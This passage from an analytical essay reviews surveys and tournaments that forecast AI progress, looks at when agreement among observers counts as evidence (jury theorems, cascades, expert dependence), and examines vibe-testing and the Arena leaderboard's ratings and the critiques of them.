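*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, says the dates for full automation are later because it also requires companies to adopt the technology. Respondents may well have assumed this, but the definition requires only that machines "could be built" to do the work, so slow adoption should make no difference. AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, so it is unlikely that one group happened to be more sceptical.

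Thinking about tasks may lead people to imagine things computers already do well, while thinking about occupations may remind them of nurses and plumbers. Whatever the cause, quoting only one of the dates can make the same researchers seem to expect fast or slow progress. AI Impacts reports both dates, along with the wide disagreement among individuals.

A smaller change of wording also affects the answers. Researchers can ask in how many years there will be a 50% chance of human-level AI, or how likely it is to exist in, say, 20 years. Zhang and colleagues found that the first version gave timelines 57% shorter, so if answers to the second implied a wait of 40 years, answers to the first would imply about 17.

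Analysing the answers involves further choices. Each respondent supplies only three points, such as the years for 10%, 50% and 90% probability, so the analyst has to draw a curve through them and then combine everyone's curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of combining the curves and found that the year for 50% changed little, while the shape of the curve changed more.

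### A tournament and a panel

Most survey respondents have no practice at forecasting and never learn how accurate their forecasts were. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on this with a forecasting tournament in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 169 people forecast catastrophic risks over four months, with several stages of deliberation. About half were experts and half were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events.

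By 2025 the institute could score some of the short-term questions, and both experts and superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Experts had given four results, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an average probability of about 25%. Superforecasters, whose skill at forecasting elections and wars did not carry over to AI, had given them about 10%.

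The institute now runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and superforecasters, and also surveys the general public. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a programme of monthly surveys, so that people answer again as events unfold.

*Introducing LEAP* reports that, on one question from the panel's launch, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A critic pointed out that panellists had been choosing which of three scenarios would fit best, and that reality might not closely match any of them. The institute agreed to correct this.

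The critic's other objection was more serious, though the critic was less sure of it. The question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, so the answers can be read as probabilities only if forecasters expected the panel to be nearly unanimous. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20% for "rapid" despite thinking rapid progress has no chance of happening.

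In April and May 2026 the panel gave its view on artificial general intelligence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%.

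In the same survey, panellists forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, or one doubling every seven months. That is almost exactly the long-run average for time horizons since 2019. Had they used the faster recent trend, with a doubling time of about four and a half months, they would have forecast about 5.5 hours. They continued the wrong trend, but they don't seem to have misread where AI stood, since the survey included that information.

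The panel has revised its views upwards. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, roughly halving the gap between the groups.

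### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared a range of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened over the previous 18 months (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders, he found, were mostly slightly too optimistic. Readers who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

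| What Todd scored | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
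| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A Millennium-type problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical panellist missed by more than he did. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

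Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also thought about test scores on the wrong scale. He now expects the same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% to raise it later from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. In both cases he knew the current scores but extrapolated from them incorrectly.

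Not every forecast was too low. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd's choice of items favours the conclusion that people underestimated the pace of progress. Three of the six in the table concern mathematics or programming, where companies have concentrated their training. A fourth, the time horizon, is mostly about software, so these four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Todd chose which of the panel's questions to discuss, but he did not write them, which limits how far he could have tilted the result.

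A different selection of forecasts can give the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September, five had been settled and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that it would make radiologists obsolete. Extreme predictions attract attention, so a list of the loudest will contain many that expected progress too soon. The ledger also counts a prediction as missed if it comes true a year late, while Todd would count it as nearly right.

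Even a single forecast can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

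Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts have predicted much faster progress on real work than has occurred. He compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes inside those companies at an 80% success rate. The task lengths implied by the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long. Extrapolations from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison shows that people can underestimate AI's test scores while overestimating the work it can do inside a company. It doesn't show that Todd scored the METR forecasts wrongly, because those forecasters were predicting results on METR's own tests.

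By November, some of the forecasters who expected the fastest progress thought they had underestimated it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario had not reached until five months later. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. Their new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain.

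### Wrong together or scattered?

Individual experts disagree widely about AI. Estimates from Hanson's respondents ranged from less than 0.5% of the way to human level to beyond it, and in the 2016 survey a few people's answers implied a wait of more than 1,000 years. The median of such guesses would be close to the truth if they were scattered evenly around it, but on mathematics the typical researcher, superforecaster and member of the public all expected much less progress than happened. Combining their answers could not remove their shared error.

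Over shorter periods, experts have sometimes done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest miss Epoch AI picks out was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 points too low.

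In August 2025, Todd expected a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026, and even that was more optimistic than most of the panel. Another group had already predicted the 2025 score almost exactly. The difference may be due to their starting points. Forecasters who accepted the 24% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model needed to add only 16 points to reach the 2025 score, fewer than those who started from a lower figure.

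Specialists who follow the measurements closely can also be wrong, though not badly. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, above the roughly 20 hours that the long-run trend implied. She gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By November the newest models had reached roughly a working week, at the edge of that range. Her median was too low, but she had allowed for something close to what happened, which a single date or an average of many dates would not have shown.

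## When is agreement among observers evidence?

Whether agreement is good evidence depends largely on whether the people who agree would have disagreed if the claim had been false. If three doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, the patient has more reason to believe it than if only one had done so. But researchers, superforecasters and the public all underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so their agreement did not protect them from error.

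### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how likely a majority is to be right. Suppose 11 judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. The probability that at least six of them are right is

P = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11−*k*), for *k* from 6 to 11

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* judges from 11. This comes to about 75%, even though no single judge does better than 60%. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse.

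The theorem assumes that the question has two possible answers, one of which is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. "Is AI progressing fast?" doesn't meet this condition until people agree on what counts as fast. The theorem also assumes that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the judges err independently. Independence means that, for someone who already knows the correct answer, learning that one judge got it wrong doesn't help predict whether another did.

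Condorcet's reasoning implies that larger groups of judges are more reliable and that very large ones are almost never wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both conclusions as controversial. In a 2016 working paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the judges' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence.

A majority can be less accurate than a single judge, even when each judge is right more often than not. Suppose half of all questions about AI are straightforward, and each judge gets 90% of those right. On the other half, the public evidence is misleading, and each judge gets only 30% right. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. Even if the judges err independently within each half, a majority of 11 gets nearly all the straightforward questions right but only about 8% of the misleading ones, or 54% of the total. For a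 very large group, the total falls to 50%, compared with 60% for a single judge.

### The effective number of observers

Observers often give estimates rather than yes-or-no answers. Suppose *n* people estimate the length of task a new model can complete. Their errors average zero, each has variance *s*², and the average correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of the group's average estimate is then

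(1/*n*²) × [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] = (*s*²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

In the first bracket, *ns*² comes from the individual errors and the rest comes from pairs of people erring together. The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of observers:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A hundred observers with *r* = 0.3 are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about three, independent observers. Asking more people hardly helps, because *m*, the equivalent number of independent observers, can never exceed 1/*r*.

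| Average correlation | 10 observers are worth | 100 are worth | 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Ten people with almost independent errors therefore provide twice as much evidence as a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. Without a measurement of *r* among people who follow AI, we can't use the formula to calculate exactly how many independent opinions theirs are equivalent to. But it does show that reducing the correlation can matter far more than adding people.

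The formula leaves out any bias that all the observers share. If everyone's estimate is off by the same amount *b*, on top of their individual errors, the expected squared error of the group's average is

*b*² + *s*²/*m*

and adding observers shrinks only the second term. Suppose a model can complete tasks of 20 hours, but people's estimates centre on 12 hours with a standard deviation of six. A single observer's typical error is √(64 + 36) = 10 hours. For the average of 100 independent observers it is √(64 + 0.36), or about 8.02 hours, and no number of observers can bring it below eight.

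The 100 observers' average would also seem very precise, because the average of another such group would probably differ from it by less than an hour. But the spread of opinions only measures how much people disagree with one another, so it can't show how far they all are from the truth. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* therefore treats the absence of bias as a separate assumption from uncorrelated errors.

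### Informational cascades

Errors can become correlated even when everyone reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed this with a model of people who face the same decision one after another.

Suppose people take turns posting a verdict on a new AI model, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has tried the model privately, and each trial points to the right verdict 60% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier verdicts but not the trials behind them.

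The first person posts whatever their own trial suggests. If the second person's trial points the same way, they post the same verdict. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin. If the first two verdicts are both favourable, together they slightly outweigh a single bad trial, so the third person should post a favourable verdict whatever their own trial suggested. That verdict gives the fourth person no new information, so they are in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

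If each trial is right with probability *p*, the chance that the group eventually settles on the right verdict is

*p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

If each person alone would be right with probability *p* = 0.6, a cascade settles on the right answer about 63% of the time. A thousand people who agree because of a cascade are therefore barely more reliable than one person, and less reliable than a majority of 11 independent judges. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

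A group's agreement can be even less informative when the first person to judge is better informed than the rest. If the first person's trials are right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, the second person should defer to the first, and so should everyone after that. The group's verdicts then reflect only the first person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first person were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second would then rely on their own evidence.

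Since so little information supports a cascade, a small amount of public evidence can break it. When trials are right 75% of the time, the chance of reaching the right verdict after a thousand people is 81%. That chance rises to 98% if an average of ten extra trials become public. A sudden swing in opinion about an AI model may therefore reflect very little new evidence.

People can also avoid getting stuck in a wrong cascade by sharing their evidence along with their conclusions. If everyone posts their prompts and the model's answers, later readers can add up the trials themselves, and enough contrary results will eventually overturn a mistaken conclusion.

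### An experiment on social influence

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times in a row. Between answers, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the last two. They earned money for accuracy and had no incentive to conform.

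When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The students became more confident even though the true answer was more likely to lie near the edge of the group's range, or outside it.

A simple identity explains how people can converge without the group becoming more accurate:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

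Here collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth, individual errors are also squared, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 10 and two people guess 6 and 12. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The diversity is 9, and the collective error is 1. If they change their guesses to 8 and 10, their average individual error falls to 2, but the collective error is still 1 because the average guess is still 9. An outsider would then have more reason to trust either person alone, but no more reason to trust the pair's average.

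A few enormous guesses distorted the averages shown to students, which weakens the experiment. For the murders question, the average first estimate was 838, while the true figure was 198. Most guesses were too low, so the inflated averages happened to push students towards the truth, and Lorenz and colleagues think this is why the collective error fell slightly. The harm was also smaller on easier questions.

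*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the Zurich result surprising because earlier work had found that statistics or arguments from a group made its members more accurate. Timing may explain some of the conflict. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that seeing other people's votes improves a group's decision if everyone has first voted independently, but makes it worse otherwise.

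### Watching the same launches

People who follow AI rarely form their first impressions independently. When a company releases a model, most of them see the same demonstrations, which the company chose, so any visibility bias skews their impressions in the same direction. Many then read the same few commentators, some of whom may have had early access to the model. Deferring to people who know more is reasonable, but it can also start a cascade in which observers follow a leader.

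The reports in late 2024 that AI had "hit a wall" show how hard it can be to count independent sources. An article added evidence if its writer had made separate enquiries, but not if it only repeated what The Information and Bloomberg had reported, however many outlets did the same.

Outsiders also share a blind spot, because they can't try unreleased models. Asking more outsiders doesn't remove it. Before OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a poll of a thousand ChatGPT users could not have revealed that AI could do this.

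When people rely on the same source, such as a demonstration, their agreement is no more reliable than that source. If the demonstration is representative, everyone who relies on it will be right.

### Do followers count?

Philosophers disagree about how much someone who relies on another person's opinion can add to it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He uses likelihood ratios to show that the followers add nothing. Let *H* be the claim that AI progress has sped up, *X* the fact that the guru believes it, and *Y* the fact that a follower agrees. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is

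[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

Suppose the guru is twice as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. The first factor is then 2, which raises a probability of 50% to 67%. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the second factor is 1 and the probability stays at 67%.

Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. But a follower who checks the guru's reasons might agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false. That follower's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true, raising its probability from about 67% to 80%.

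Goldman therefore rejects the idea of just counting the experts on each side. A small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. He adds that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice would not have better reason to believe the creationists. *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption.

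The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that one person's belief can depend on another's and still add support. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains her argument with the example of Chad, a student who copies an answer from his classmate Beth in a logic exam. If Chad checks the answer before copying it, his agreement is evidence that the answer passed a check. If he considers only whether Beth is usually right, his agreement is still evidence that she is reliable. Lackey accepts that Chad adds nothing if he copies blindly, but attributes this to his irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth.

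Suppose Beth is right 80% of the time, and Chad checks her answers, catching half of her mistakes and never rejecting a correct answer. They agree on the 80% of questions that Beth gets right and the 10% where Chad misses her mistake. When they agree, they are therefore right 80/90, or 89%, of the time, compared with 80% for Beth alone.

Barnett replies that irrationality can't explain every case in which extra opinions add nothing. Suppose two methods of telling a chick's sex are each right 90% of the time and impossible to misapply. One person uses the first method and says the chick is female, while millions use the second and say it is male. The millions may all be rational and may never have met, but their agreement counts as only one opinion, because once one of them had answered, anyone could have predicted the others' answers. Similarly, a thousand people who test the same model with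 the same famous puzzle have run something close to one test.

A person's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. It isn't enough that they might have disagreed. Barnett describes someone who rolls a die, gives the opposite of Beth's answer if it lands on six, and otherwise copies her. Nobody can predict whether this person will agree with Beth, but their agreement shows only that the die didn't land on six. Goldman and Lackey both allow that a critical follower can be more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one, so their positions are closer in practice than the dispute suggests.

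### Miller's three conditions

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller objects that Goldman's approach undervalues cooperation. Scientists who divide up a problem and criticise one another's work are not independent, but their joint conclusion may deserve more trust than the same conclusion from people working alone. Miller instead asks whether shared knowledge is the best explanation for a group's agreement. People can also agree by luck, because of a common bias, or for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists published a joint report that hid their major disagreements about safe radiation doses, partly because they feared losing authority to physicists.

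Miller proposes three conditions that make knowledge the most likely explanation for agreement. One of these, *social calibration*, requires people to share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Delegates at a 1994 United Nations population conference appeared to reach a consensus, but one study found that they had left terms such as "women's empowerment" open to different interpretations. Agreement that "AI is progressing fast" can be superficial in the same way if some people mean the level AI has reached and others mean its rate of improvement.

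*Apparent consilience of evidence* requires that several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion and that the group doesn't ignore evidence against it. Miller asks only for apparent consilience because experts can reasonably disagree about how to combine different kinds of evidence. A claim about overall AI progress would meet this condition better with support from a benchmark, a trial that times people at work, and a study of companies' output than with support from three programming benchmarks.

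Varied evidence is still not enough if the people who produce it have the same interests. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, with several kinds of study supporting it. If tobacco companies had funded all the studies, their influence would explain the agreement better than knowledge would. He therefore also requires *social diversity*, meaning that the consensus includes people with different backgrounds and interests. For AI, this would mean including people who don't work for AI companies or invest in them, and people who don't program for a living.

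Diversity among observers doesn't guarantee that their biases will cancel out. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Miller identifies several separate influences that favoured this mistake. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. The stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies had little interest in replacing long-term treatment with a single course of antibiotics. People who discuss AI can also have different reasons for the same bias. Investors may want to believe that progress is fast because they would profit from it, and campaigners because it would make their warnings more urgent.

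Agreement can meet Miller's conditions to different degrees, and a claim can be true even if the agreement about it meets none of them. But such agreement gives outsiders no extra reason to believe the claim, so they have to examine the evidence behind it.

### Fifty commentators and five testers

Suppose a company releases a video of its new model preparing a firm's accounts. Fifty commentators watch it, and all conclude that the model is much better than its predecessor at office work in general. An accountant, a lawyer, an architect, a translator and a hospital administrator each give both models tasks from their own work, without consulting one another. All five find the new model clearly better.

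If the commentators' claim is true, the company might have a 90% chance of producing such an impressive video. If it is false, the chance might still be 60%, because the company can choose the best of many attempts. The video then has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5. Commentators who have seen the video are equally likely to be impressed whether the claim is true or false, so their 50 opinions add no evidence beyond the video itself. Someone who wrongly counted the opinions as independent would multiply 1.5 by itself 50 times and get a likelihood ratio of more than 600 million.

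Suppose each tester has a 70% chance of finding a clear improvement if the claim is true and a 35% chance if it is false. Each favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each unfavourable one has a ratio of 30/65, or about 0.46. If the testers' errors are independent, we can multiply the ratios:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
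| All 50 commentators agree | 1.5 | 60% |
| All five testers find an improvement | 32 | 97% |
| Four of the five do | 7.4 | 88% |
| Three of the five do | 1.7 | 63% |

On these invented figures, even a three-to-two split among the testers is slightly stronger evidence than unanimity among the commentators.

A commentator can still add evidence by using their own judgement. Suppose one of the 50 is an accountant who examines the finished accounts in the video. The accountant would endorse them 90% of the time if the claim is true, but only 45% of the time if it is false. An endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability from 60% to 75% and adds more evidence than the other 49 opinions combined.

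The testers' advantage disappears if they share a bias or if someone has selected their reports. If enthusiasm for new models gives each tester a 75% chance of reporting an improvement when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, five favourable reports raise the probability that the claim is true only to 75%. If the company asked 100 people to test the model and published the five most favourable reports, they would provide almost no evidence, because even without a shared bias about 35 people would have reported an improvement if the claim were false.

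## Can personal impressions be collected in a comparable form?

People who try a new model on their own work can provide more evidence than a large audience watching the same demonstration. But they usually choose their own prompts and have their own idea of a good answer, so their judgments are hard to compare. Researchers could record what each person tested and how they judged it, or ask everyone to vote for the better of two answers and combine the votes.

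### What people do when they vibe-test

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about how they evaluate AI models. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Most often, they tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted into their work. Nearly all the volunteers were AI specialists or other technical people, so the percentages may not apply to the general public.

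The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. They concluded that a vibe-test has two parts that vary from person to person: what the user tests and how the user judges the answers. One reviewer, for example, tested models by asking them to explain a concept to a non-technical audience in terms of cooking, and judged the answers by their clarity, tone and familiarity. Someone else could have run the same prompt and cared more about brevity.

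To find out how much these choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues compared pairs of models on short programming problems. They wrote profiles of four imaginary users and had an AI model rewrite each problem as that user might have put it. AI judges then chose the better answer from that user's point of view, unless only one answer was correct, in which case it won automatically. One of the pairs was GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o:

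| Imaginary user | GPT-5.1's wins, original prompts | Neutrally reworded prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

The beginner would have preferred the older model on the original prompts, and the advanced developer the newer one. The problems were the same for both users, so the difference came from their criteria. Personalising the prompts reversed the beginner's preference, so the same beginner could have reported that AI had got worse or that it had greatly improved, depending on how they phrased their requests.

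The reversal is the less certain of these two findings, because AI judges stood in for the users, and GPT-5.1 was itself one of the judges. Itzhak and colleagues asked six graduate students to judge a small sample of answers in the same way. The students agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. Agreement was low on personalised prompts, but the sample contained only eight such comparisons, so the researchers called that result inconclusive.

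Two honest users can reach opposite verdicts on a model because they judged it by different standards. Unless readers know what each user asked for and wanted from an answer, they can't tell whether the two disagree about the model.

### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, leaves the prompts and the criteria to its visitors but collects every verdict in the same form, as a vote between two answers. To turn the votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a rating *R*. The probability that model A beats model B is

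P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and a computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The 400 puts the ratings on a scale like that of Elo ratings in chess. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. An expected win rate of 78% corresponds to a gap of

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(0.78/0.22) ≈ 220 points

A typical model on the site gained about that much between May 2023 and August 2024.

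Ratings are fairer than simple win rates because they account for the strength of the opponents. A model that wins half its votes against opponents rated 1,300 gets a rating of 1,300, while one that wins 70% of its votes against opponents rated 1,100 gets only about 1,247. Ratings can also compare models that were never matched directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C about 76% of the time. This helps in judging progress because old models often become unavailable before their successors are released.

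However, the ratings are only relative. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so a rating can't show whether a model's answers are good enough for anyone's purposes.

### What voters reward

A single ranking can also hide disagreements between users. Suppose half the voters are beginners who prefer model A 90% of the time, and the other half are experts who prefer model B 90% of the time. Each model wins half the votes, so they get the same rating, even though neither group thinks they are equally good. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the general problem that the standard method treats real differences between users as noise around an agreed ranking.

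*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 of the site's active users. On average, a user's own ranking correlated with the overall one at only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 under the Elo method used in chess. But these users had submitted an average of just 59 different prompts each, and there were about 20 models to rank, so many of the personal rankings would have differed from the overall one by chance alone. The large gap between the two methods' results is another reason to doubt that so few votes can reveal a person's true ranking.

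Voters also respond to an answer's style. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how LMSYS, which then ran the site, tried to separate style from substance by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in the answers' length and in their use of headings, bold text and lists. If voters tend to prefer longer answers, the length term accounts for that preference, so a model no longer gets credit for being long-winded. Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

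Correcting for style may also remove some real quality. LMSYS pointed out that explaining the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, and that the data can't fully separate length from quality. Arena later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known criticism of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It examined data on two million votes and 243 models, and argued that the site's practices favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

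Singh and colleagues complained mainly about selective testing, in which companies could enter several unnamed versions of a model, see how each scored and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical, because every score depends partly on luck. If a company enters 27 copies of one model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this by secretly entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

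LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* countered that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was noise. The site also rejected a simulation in which private testing raised scores by about 100 points, arguing that the critics had chosen the spread of the versions' scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimated that the advantage was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in. New votes do remove the luck, but only after they arrive, and a model attracts the most attention on the day of its launch.

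LMArena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model, but this is true only if the company releases the version it tested. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site acknowledged that Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta released a different model to the public, as Willison noted, so the entry's rating was a poor guide to the model people could use.

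Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. The site's operators replied that they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Models that appear less often get less precise ratings, and their developers receive fewer visitor prompts that they could use for training.

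The critics tested how much such data might help by training a model on different mixtures. When the site's share of the data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. Still, the experiment shows that training on the site's prompts can raise a score on similar prompts without a comparable gain in general ability.

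The site has since changed several of its rules, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since July 2025 it has given more weight to less frequent comparisons, which should stop unequal exposure from biasing the ratings. In September 2025 it began filtering out people who seem to vote arbitrarily. It also started marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has enough votes after its release.

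Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that the site now publishes a list of retired models and the code behind its rankings. But companies may still test several versions in private, and the site shares those results only with them, so outsiders don't know how many versions a company tested to get its best score.

### When two votes decide first place

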